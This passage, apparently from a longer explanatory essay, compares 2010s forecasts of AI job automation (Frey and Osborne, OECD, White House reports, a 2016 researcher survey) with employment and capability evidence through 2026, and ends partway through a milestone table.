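# Did general AI capability arrive before job automation? The 2010s expectation and the record to 2026

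## Defining general capability and job automation so that they can be dated

The events of late 2026 fit poorly with what many economists, officials and technologists expected in the 2010s. They expected artificial intelligence (AI) to take over paid work one narrow task at a time, with broadly capable systems following decades later. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI system, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Two weeks later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation*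 (2026) put US unemployment at 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a less famous result from the same month. The research group Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two at the top of its own capabilities index, but none met its standard for an employee.

"General capability" and "job automation" each cover events that may be many years apart, and people who disagree about which came first are often dating different events. Each term therefore needs a definition narrow enough to be matched to a date.

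### Some vocabulary

Narrow AI is a system built and trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as filtering spam. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) draws the usual contrast with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could perform any intellectual task a human can. Because narrow systems were limited in this way, a firm that wanted software to sort complaints by mood typically had to collect thousands of labelled complaints, then collect new labelled examples for the next task.

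A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. It picks up many skills this way, because the text includes translations, sums, arguments and computer code. Users ask for what they want in ordinary words.

An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. A plain chatbot can tell a customer what the refund policy is, while an agent can read the complaint, look up the order, decide what to do next and issue the refund.

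A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are the main way to date a capability, because each score belongs to a particular system on a particular day. But a high score is weaker evidence that a system can do the work the tasks represent than that it can do the tasks themselves, as Epoch's office test illustrates. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the independent evaluator METR, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

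### Three thresholds for general capability

General capability here means one system's ability to do many different cognitive tasks without being rebuilt for each. This definition doesn't specify how many tasks the system must do or how well it must do them.

The lowest reasonable bar is that one system does many tasks without task-specific training. The standard example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) explains that strong performance on a language task had typically required further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without changing the model, giving it only a written instruction or an instruction with worked examples (typically 10 to 100). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge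 questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, which matched or beat systems trained specially for the task. It did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests. Even this bar is imprecise, because how well a system must perform to count as doing a task is a matter of judgment. An earlier, smaller model had already attempted another set of factual questions without task-specific training and got 4% right.

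A much higher bar is that one system matches skilled people on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of a related standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides a standard psychological model of human abilities into ten equally weighted domains, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and tests machines with adapted versions of psychological tests for people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both models are now old, so the pattern across domains is of more lasting interest than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

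That unevenness makes the threshold hard to date. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, a system can score 90% overall and still be crippled by a zero in one domain. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads their definition as requiring parity across the whole profile, and points out that the definition leaves open whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted. The date also depends on whose skill sets the bar. A well-educated adult cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis or do a tax accountant's job. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out specialised know-how, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

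*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the whole approach, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. That may be right as a theory of intelligence, but it matters less here because the question is about jobs, which consist of things humans can do. A 2016 survey of AI researchers used a stricter human standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

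The last threshold defines capability by work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". From the start, readers confused this definition with one based on human intelligence. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), for example, explained the phrase as making machines smarter than people. OpenAI has since become less specific. Altman's *Our principles* (2026) keeps the mission of AGI that benefits everyone but does not repeat the definition.

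The Charter's wording settles part of the question before anyone looks at evidence. If machines outperform people at most economically valuable work, then machines are able to do most of that work, because the two clauses mean nearly the same thing. Nobody could discover that general capability in this sense had arrived while most work remained beyond machines. The reverse order is almost as hard to get. Machines that had already taken over most paid work would have given about the best proof imaginable that they could do it. (The exception is a machine that does the job worse than a person but so cheaply that employers switch anyway.)

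The Charter also uses the plural "systems". Read literally, its definition would cover several thousand narrow programs, each the best in the world at one job, even if none were general. The task-by-task automation expected in the 2010s would then, if completed, produce AGI by OpenAI's definition. Evidence can still settle how long the delay is between machines becoming able to do most work and employers using them for it.

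Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the overlap by giving the economic idea a separate name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. They say some strategically important kinds of AI could come before AGI and others after it.

### Three thresholds for job automation

Job automation means machines doing work that people were paid to do. Here too, the low bar is that AI does some paid tasks. AI met it in customer service some time ago. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of 5,172 customer support agents, found that an AI assistant raised the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average, with the least experienced gaining most. AI can meet this bar without anyone losing a job, and employment may even rise.

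The middle bar is a fall in employment in particular occupations because machines do the work. Meeting it requires evidence of both the fall and its cause. The fall can happen without layoffs if firms stop replacing people who leave.

The highest bar is a durable fall in total employment or a durable rise in unemployment. Requiring the change to be durable excludes ordinary recessions and guards against noisy data. In its December 2026 release, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000. Unemployment alone can also mislead, because it doesn't count people who stop looking for work. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the number of unemployed Americans fell by about 900,000, but the same household survey showed a slight fall in the number in work and a drop of about a million in the labour force. Dating this threshold therefore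 requires tracking the share of adults in work, which fell from 59.6% to 59.3% over that year.

As an example of an unmistakable case, Anthropic calculates in its research on labour market impacts that laying off the tenth of workers most exposed to AI would raise US unemployment from 4% to 13%.

Putting the two sets of thresholds together gives nine possible questions about order.

| General capability | AI does some paid tasks | Employment in particular occupations falls | Total employment falls or unemployment rises durably |
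|---|---|---|---|
| One system does many tasks without task-specific training | | | |
| One system matches skilled people on most cognitive tasks | | | |
| AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work | | | |

Each empty cell stands for a comparison between two dates, and which date comes first depends on the cell. Moving down the table generally makes the capability date later, which favours "jobs first", while moving right makes the jobs date later, which favours "capability first". Two people can agree on every fact and still give opposite answers if one compares GPT-3 with the national unemployment rate and the other compares the Charter's AGI with a chatbot that sorts complaints. In the bottom row, the definition itself partly determines the answer.

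### From feasibility to displacement: the case of customer service

Several things have to happen between a machine's first success at a task and a worker's lost job. The task has to be technically feasible, meaning that a system can do it to an acceptable standard. Enough of an occupation's tasks have to be feasible for the occupation to be exposed. Exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Firms then have to adopt the technology. Economists call its spread through firms and households diffusion. Displacement, a fall in employment or hiring because machines do the work, can happen only after adoption.

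Customer service representatives make a good test case because the evidence covers every link between AI capability and job automation. The United States had about 2.8 million of them in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 5% decline by 2034, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025).

The most careful evidence on feasibility comes from a randomised experiment that the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results, which cover 647 service workers and 680,676 customer chats. Some workers handled every chat themselves. Others supervised an agent that dealt with standardised problems on its own, and they took over when it got stuck. Chats became shorter, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem, but ratings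 for the chats open to the agent dropped substantially. Taking over worked well when the agent had met a technical problem it could not solve, but much less well once the customer was angry, partly because the workers then put in less effort. Alibaba judged fewer than 10% of chats suitable for the agent, but that share describes a system from 2024 and is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The finding about angry customers may last longer, since calming people down is part of the job.

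Exposure looks far higher. Anthropic puts 90% of tasks in office and administrative work, the group that includes customer service, within theoretical reach of language models. Its stricter measure, "observed exposure", counts only tasks that show up in work-related use of Claude and gives more weight to full automation than to assistance, so it combines exposure with adoption. Customer service representatives score 70.1% on it, second only to computer programmers, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The 70% score and Alibaba's 10% of chats conflict less than they seem to, because a task can count as exposed if AI makes a person twice as fast at it, whereas a chat was suitable for Alibaba's agent only if the agent could resolve the whole thing.

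Employers that adopt AI do not necessarily cut staff. The research firm Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in the autumn of 2025. *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) reports that, beyond the 20% in its title, 55% had kept staffing stable while handling more customers. A later release from the same survey, *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (2026), reports that 31% were carrying out or planning AI-driven layoffs by early 2027, and 63% were shrinking their frontline staff gradually by not replacing leavers. Depending on the wording, then, either 20% or 63% of these employers were cutting jobs. The 63% figure includes no layoffs, and the reductions it counts may not all be due to AI.

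Displacement has probably begun, though the evidence is mixed. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that worldwide call-centre headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but timing alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from middle-income countries, where call-centre jobs followed the same trend as other office jobs until OpenAI released ChatGPT, then stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing. A general slump is therefore an unlikely explanation, though other causes specific to call centres remain possible.

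By contrast, the outsourcing industry in the Philippines, a centre of the trade, employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Outsourcing there covers more than answering calls, so both reports can be correct. The middle column of the table therefore depends heavily on how broadly one defines an occupation.

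Even clear displacement in one occupation can leave national employment statistics almost unchanged. Of the former call-centre workers whom Revelio Labs tracked into new jobs, half went to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay, and official statistics would count all of them as employed. One occupation is also a small part of the labour force. If the United States lost 5.3% of its customer service representatives, about 150,000 people in a labour force of 170 million would lose their jobs, which would raise the unemployment rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point if none of them found other work. If the entire occupation disappeared at once, unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 5.7%.

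## 2011 to 2017: forecasts that machines would take jobs one by one, and how those jobs fared

In the 2010s, forecasters tried to work out which of several hundred occupations, including customer service, machines would take over first.

### Who expected jobs to go first

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did much to start the discussion with their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*. They argued that digital technology was improving faster than workers and companies could adapt. Google's self-driving car was one of their main examples, because economists had recently treated driving in traffic as work that only people could do. Their 2014 book, *The Second Machine Age*, still treated many tasks as work for humans, including coming up with new ideas and the more complex kinds of communication.

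Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, was more pessimistic. In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), he argued that specialised software and robots alone could cause lasting mass unemployment. He treated machines with human-like general intelligence as a separate and far more speculative subject.

The US government took a similar view of the technology but was calmer about the consequences. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016), the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It reasoned that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could extend one into a general system. In the short term, it expected AI's main economic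 effect to be the automation of tasks that machines could not do before, with low-wage jobs suffering most. It also concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

The Executive Office of the President published a companion report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, in December 2016. Its covering letter described human-level general AI as unlikely within 20 years, and the report listed social intelligence, creativity and human judgment among the things AI could not replicate. In an interview quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, President Obama said that most people were worrying about whether a machine would replace them at work, and few about the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might far surpass our own.

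The government's economists expected job losses in particular occupations, not mass unemployment. They pointed out that about 6% of American jobs disappear every three months as businesses shrink or close, while slightly more appear elsewhere. The fair way to judge their forecast is by how those particular occupations fared.

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, held a similar view. In 2014, when he was president of the startup fund Y Combinator, he told a Wall Street Journal conference that a computer doctor would beat a human doctor at crunching numbers. For cases needing judgment, creativity or empathy, he said, "we are nowhere near any computer system that is any good at this". At the same conference nine years later, he said that creativity had been easier for AI than people thought, and that he would not have predicted GPT-4 a decade earlier (Jones, 2023, *How Sam Altman got it wrong on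 a key part of AI*). He did not say that he had been wrong about judgment or empathy.

Altman had already described the reversal in April 2022, when OpenAI released a system that draws pictures from written descriptions. In *DALL•E 2*, he recalled that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would affect physical work first, then cognitive work, and perhaps creative work someday. He wrote that it now looked as though the order would be the opposite. He was launching a product at the time, and his account is simpler than the forecasts were, since most forecasters expected routine office work to be automated early too. But he was right that nearly everyone put creative work last. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now pretty sure AI is net job creating*, he now believes AI has so far created more jobs than it has eliminated, which he had not expected.

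### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

None of these people had a method for ranking occupations. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University supplied one in *The Future of Employment* (2013), the source of the claim that 47% of American jobs are at risk from computers. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) counted more than 4,100 citations of the paper by August 2019, and researchers had applied its scores to countries from Finland to South Africa.

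Economists already had a standard theory of computers and jobs. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had argued in 2003 that computers replace people in routine tasks, meaning tasks that follow rules a programmer can write down. Their examples of non-routine work included driving through city traffic and reading handwriting. Ten years later machines could do some of both, so Frey and Osborne dropped the restriction. They argued that with enough data, machines could learn almost any task that avoided three engineering bottlenecks:

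- Perception and manipulation. Robots struggled to identify objects in a cluttered room, handle irregular ones and recover after dropping something.
- Creative intelligence. Producing something new was easy. The hard part was stating what makes a new thing good clearly enough to put it in a program. A subtle joke, for instance, would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's.
- Social intelligence. Computers were poor at recognising emotion and worse at responding to it, and chat programs still could not pass for human in an annual contest.

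They thought jobs that depended heavily on any of these were unlikely to go in the next decade or two.

To quantify the theory, Frey and Osborne took 702 occupations, covering 138 million American jobs, from O\*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation's tasks and rates the abilities it requires. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of the 70 occupations they felt most confident about labelling. They gave an occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job, provided the data were available, and a 0 otherwise. Coelli and Borland list 37 occupations labelled 1, including taxi drivers, cashiers, accountants and technical writers, and 33 labelled 0, including surgeons, chief executives, waiters and housekeeping cleaners.

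A statistical model then extended these judgments to the whole list. Frey and Osborne described each occupation with nine O\*NET ratings that stood for the bottlenecks:

| Bottleneck | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; cramped or awkward work space |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

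On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is a low level and open-heart surgery is a high one.

The model assumes that every occupation has a hidden "automatability" value, f, which depends on its nine ratings. A standard formula converts f into a probability between 0 and 1:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne calculated f from the nine ratings with a Gaussian process classifier, which they found worked better than a simple weighted sum. The classifier is more flexible because it assumes only that occupations with similar ratings have similar values of f, and that this similarity fades as the ratings grow further apart. A job much like those labelled 1 gets a high probability, and a job unlike any of the 70 gets one closer to 50%.

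Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times with different halves. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, against 0.827 for the weighted sum. The classifier was therefore good at predicting how the workshop would have labelled a job, but the test couldn't show whether the workshop's labels were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody could check a label until machines had taken over the occupation.

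Occupations with at least a 0.7 probability of automation counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of American workers in 2010. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones. Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

That wording is much weaker than the version that became famous. It concerns what machines could do, and Frey and Osborne declined to forecast how employment would change. But they encouraged the stronger reading by suggesting that the probabilities could serve as a rough timeline. On that timeline, transport, factory work and most office support would be automated in a first wave. Automation would then slow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, and a second wave would come only once machines had acquired creative and social intelligence.

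The proposed sequence has proved less accurate than the list of bottlenecks. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, see progress on all three bottlenecks, but some of their most direct evidence concerns the two that were expected to last longest. In a 2024 experiment they cite, people rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes written by people. In another, from 2025, language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, against 56% for humans. In 2013 even passing such a test looked out of reach, though passing one does not show that a model could calm an angry customer.

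### The OECD's 9%

The best-known reply came in 2016 from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, in a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They objected that machines take over tasks, while Frey and Osborne had scored whole occupations. Two people with the same job title can do different work, and the one who spends more time with clients may be much harder to replace. Using a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, Arntz and her colleagues estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores, then calculated a new risk for each worker. They found that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk.

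The White House economists presented 9% and 47% as the two ends of a range, but the two estimates aren't independent. The lower figure starts from Frey and Osborne's scores, so it depends on the judgments made at the Oxford workshop. Coelli and Borland also doubt that differences between workers with the same job explain much of the gap. The survey sorted people into only 39 broad occupational groups, which blurs the contrast between, say, a very automatable clerical job and a less automatable one. Averaging within groups pulls scores towards the middle and leaves fewer jobs above any high threshold. The OECD paper's point about tasks is sound, but its 9% estimate is weak evidence for it.

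Coelli and Borland show that the 47% estimate depends on the threshold chosen for high risk. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the share of workers at high risk to 64%, while raising it to 0.9 cuts the share to 31%. They also find that the model gives higher risk scores to jobs requiring more dexterity, even though the need for dexterity was supposed to make jobs harder to automate. They think the gap between the two waves is probably an artefact, because a model of this type, trained on a nearly even split of ones and zeros, tends to push scores towards the extremes.

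Coelli and Borland's most basic objection is to the labels. The workshop participants labelled accountants fully automatable, although an accountant's listed tasks include interviewing staff and advising managers. The participants also assumed that the necessary data would be available, but collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Both objections are fair. Coelli and Borland also point out that accountants interpret information, which experts at the time usually considered beyond AI, but that objection is much less convincing now.

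Despite their different totals, both estimates implied that machines would take the jobs of poorly paid, less educated workers first. Using Frey and Osborne's scores, the White House economists calculated that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour and only 4% of those paying more than $40. The OECD study estimated that 44% of American workers without a high-school diploma held highly automatable jobs, against about 1% of college graduates.

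### What happened to the high-risk jobs

Coelli and Borland ran the first careful test, using employment in 701 of the 702 occupations between 2013 and 2018. Jobs in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4%, compared with 10.9% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When they used the full range of scores instead, a rise in the risk score from 0 to 1 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

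However, the scores added almost nothing to what economists already knew. When Coelli and Borland also sorted occupations by the 2003 theory of routine work, the 6.6 points shrank to 2.7 and became statistically indistinguishable from zero. Routine office and sales jobs had grown by about 1% over the five years, while the other groups had grown by 11% or 12%. A theory about rule-following software therefore predicted the weak growth in clerical work at least as well as a theory about machine learning. Some forecasts were also badly wrong. Personal care aides were in the high-risk group, but their number nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

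ITIF's *Oops*, a 2022 commentary from a Washington think tank that favours automation, compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores with employment through the end of 2021. Riskier occupations tended to do worse, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in employment change. Employment of insurance underwriters, who were near the top of the risk ranking, rose 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell 8.9%. ITIF also cited the 16 million jobs that the US economy had added since 2013. That growth is evidence against a prediction of mass job loss, but Frey and Osborne had not made that prediction.

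In the most recent test, the Chicago Fed paper, Broady and colleagues compared employment in 2019 and 2024 using two rankings, Frey and Osborne's and a newer "AI applicability" score. The newer score reflects how widely and successfully people used Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, for each occupation's activities during 2024.

On the 2013 ranking, employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. On the new ranking, which is based on actual use of a language model, the 38 occupations where AI was most applicable grew by 4%, from nearly 8.3 million jobs to 8.6 million. The occupations where it was least applicable, mostly manual ones, shrank by about 1%. Taken at face value, the 2013 scores matched later job losses and the new scores did not.

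A few occupations from the paper show how differently the two rankings treat the same work:

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | AI applicability score | Change in employment, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Fashion and other models | 0.98 | 0.35 | +131% |
| Forklift and similar drivers | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | 0.38 | +9% |
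| Housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | 0.01 | −8% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Mathematicians | 0.05 | 0.39 | −16% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |

These results are weak evidence. The comparison with the 2013 scores covers only 70 occupations, all from the two extremes of the newer ranking, so it leaves out most of the labour market. The averages also count every occupation equally, however small. Leaving out people who work as models, the clearest example, lowers the high-risk average from −3% to about −6%, the same as for the moderate group. In the low-risk group, a 55% rise among prosthodontists, a small dental specialty, counts as much as a 55% rise among management analysts would.

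Employment in the most AI-applicable occupations grew by 4%, while total US payroll employment grew by about 5% over the same period. The period includes the pandemic and ends in 2024, before agents could do much office work. Broady and colleagues make no claim about causes. Their paper is reasonable evidence that the most exposed occupations had not had large job losses by 2024, but it is not evidence about later years.

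Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" runs until about 2033, so their claim about what machines could do is still open. It could prove roughly right, at least for office work, through systems very different from the ones they had in mind.

### Drivers, radiologists and translators

Averages over hundreds of occupations hide how forecasts fail. Three occupations attracted unusually confident predictions or unusually early machines.

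Driving was the standard example of a job about to disappear. The White House economists counted 3.7 million drivers in 2015 and estimated that automated vehicles would threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million of those jobs. Their estimates ranged from 80% to 100% of heavy-truck jobs to only 30% to 40% of school bus jobs, because someone would still have to look after the children. They warned that the change could take years or decades if the technology spread slowly. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines would be able to drive trucks as well as people was 2027.

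By 2020, expectations had become more cautious. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020), writing for an MIT task force on the future of work, concluded that a major transition would not happen suddenly. Employment figures support that conclusion. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey, the United States had 1.68 million heavy-truck drivers in May 2015 and more than 2 million by 2024. The number of forklift drivers also rose, although Frey and Osborne had called their vehicles "imminently automatable".

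Driverless vehicles did arrive, but later and in fewer places than forecast. Aurora began hauling freight in Texas without a driver in 2025. Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, was providing more than 400,000 driverless rides a week by early 2026. If a full-time human driver completes about 80 rides a week, those rides equal the work of roughly 5,000 people, or a few tenths of one percent of the jobs the White House economists considered.

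The forecast for radiology failed in a different way, because the software arrived more or less on time. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025 US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, about three-quarters of all cleared medical AI devices.

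Yet demand for radiologists rose. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, and radiologists' average pay reached about $520,000, up 48% in ten years, as Deena Mousa reported that year in the magazine *Works in Progress*. This is partly because radiologists spend only a minority of their time reading scans. They spend the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and to patients, and supervising examinations. Most of the cleared tools also look for a single condition in a single type of scan, so a hospital would need dozens of them to cover one radiologist's work. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, but he still thought he was right about the direction. The Oxford workshop had labelled physicians and surgeons as not automatable.

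Translation comes closest to what the forecasters expected. Narrow translation systems worked, and a great many people used them for free. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council said that automated translation had become usable only in the previous several years and was still far from fluent. Frey and Osborne gave interpreters and translators a middling 0.38 probability of automation. Between 2019 and 2024 their employment in the United States fell by 9%, according to Broady and colleagues. Their average wages rose by 14%, but prices rose by about 23%, so their real pay fell by roughly 7%.

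Those dates don't show whether the damage came from narrow translation software or from ChatGPT, which arrived in late 2022. A 2025 paper by Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, *Lost in Translation*, helps separate the two because it compares American local labour markets between 2010 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT. Translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that without machine translation the country would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs. Because these jobs were never created, their loss is much harder to notice than layoffs. The exact number is uncertain, since places where people use Google Translate heavily may also differ in other ways. Still, the paper is the best evidence that a narrow learning system reduced employment in a skilled occupation before general ones were available.

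### Industrial robots and the older displacement

Translation suggests a broader objection to the idea that general capability came first. Narrow machines had been taking jobs for decades before anyone built a large language model. Almost half of American workers were in agriculture in 1870, compared with fewer than 2% now. According to the White House economists, computers in the late twentieth century virtually eliminated some routine occupations and reduced demand for others, and switchboard operators and filing clerks were among the vulnerable. On this view, forecasters in the 2010s had the order right and were describing something already under way.

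Industrial robots are the best-measured case. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied their effect on American workers from 1990 to 2007. They compared American areas by how much each specialised in industries that were adopting robots in Europe. Comparing areas by their own number of robots would be misleading, because factories might buy robots where business is already changing for other reasons. Employment and wages fell in the areas more exposed to robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that, nationally, one extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The total loss was around 400,000 jobs.

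Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots added 0.36 percentage points to annual productivity growth, a result the White House economists cited. They found no significant fall in total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it declined. Robots could still have caused local job losses, since an area can lose factory jobs while the country gains others, but their national effect remains in doubt.

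Machines displaced workers long before general AI, which refutes any claim that general AI came before all job automation but is a much weaker objection to a claim about automation by AI. A welding robot of the 1990s repeated movements that an engineer had programmed, and a telephone exchange followed fixed rules. If every labour-saving machine counts, job automation came first by centuries, but that doesn't show when AI began to automate jobs.

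Forecasters in the 2010s predicted a new kind of job loss. They expected machines that learn from data to move beyond routine work and displace people from driving and much of the service sector, while general AI remained decades away. Before ChatGPT arrived, the clearest loss of this kind was in translation. The estimate of 28,000 missing jobs there, even if exactly right, is about a fourteenth of Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure for robots.

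## 2016: the order AI researchers predicted, checked against what happened

Frey and Osborne relied on the judgment of one workshop in Oxford. Three years later, in the spring of 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues put a similar question to a much larger group of specialists for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, a response rate of 21%. Between them, the respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks and four occupations, and when machines would outperform people at everything. Much of the order they predicted can now be checked.

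The low response rate is less worrying because the invitation did not mention the survey's content, and respondents differed little from a random sample of non-respondents in seniority, citations or country of origin.

### How the survey produced its dates

Each question about timing came in two forms. Some respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10 or 50 years. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the median forecast.

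An average like this can hide a lot of disagreement. If half the respondents had thought an event 90% likely by 2061 and the other half 10% likely, the average would be 50%, though none of them believed that. The respondents did disagree widely. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a median of 30 years until machines outperform people at everything, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave a median of 74.

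The respondents expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. They expected replacing AI researchers to take much longer. Grace and colleagues report those forecasts by respondents' region, and the medians range from 80 years (2096) among Europeans to 124 years (2140) among North Americans.

### Why full automation came 77 years after machines that could do everything

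The survey asked about general capability in two ways. Most respondents were asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Their median estimate was 45 years, or 2061. A smaller group was asked when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which the survey called "full automation of labor". Their median estimate was 122 years, or 2138.

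Taken at face value, the forecasts were that some jobs would become automatable early, general capability (HLMI) would arrive around 2061, and the last jobs would become automatable 77 years later. But HLMI means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and occupations consist of tasks, so those machines could also do every occupation. If anything, full automation should come first, because its definition only requires that the machines could be built. The forecast that AI researchers' work would become automatable decades after HLMI has the same problem, because AI research is also a task.

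Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent had to hold these contradictory views. The most likely cause of the contradiction is how the questions were framed. Respondents estimated when four particular occupations would be automated before estimating when all occupations would be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports repeats of the survey in 2022 and 2023 and adds that respondents also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them. Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* suggests that most respondents had no worked-out view, so small changes of wording could move their answers a long way.

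Some respondents may have taken "full automation" to include the time employers would need to adopt the machines. The later surveys included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption", and the gap still exceeded sixty years in both, so this interpretation probably explains little of it. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

So the gap is poor evidence that researchers expected general capability to arrive long before human work ended. Their forecasts for individual tasks are a better test because each concerns one thing a machine either can or can't do.

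### Ten milestones, ten years later

The table takes nine of the 32 tasks, chosen to cover the full range of dates, and adds truck driving. In the surveys, a task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, get a machine to do it within a year. A task was therefore feasible by the time it was publicly demonstrated, and possibly earlier.

| Milestone | Median, in years from 2016 | Predicted year | Position in December 2026 |
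|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 3 | 2019 | No clear demonstration |
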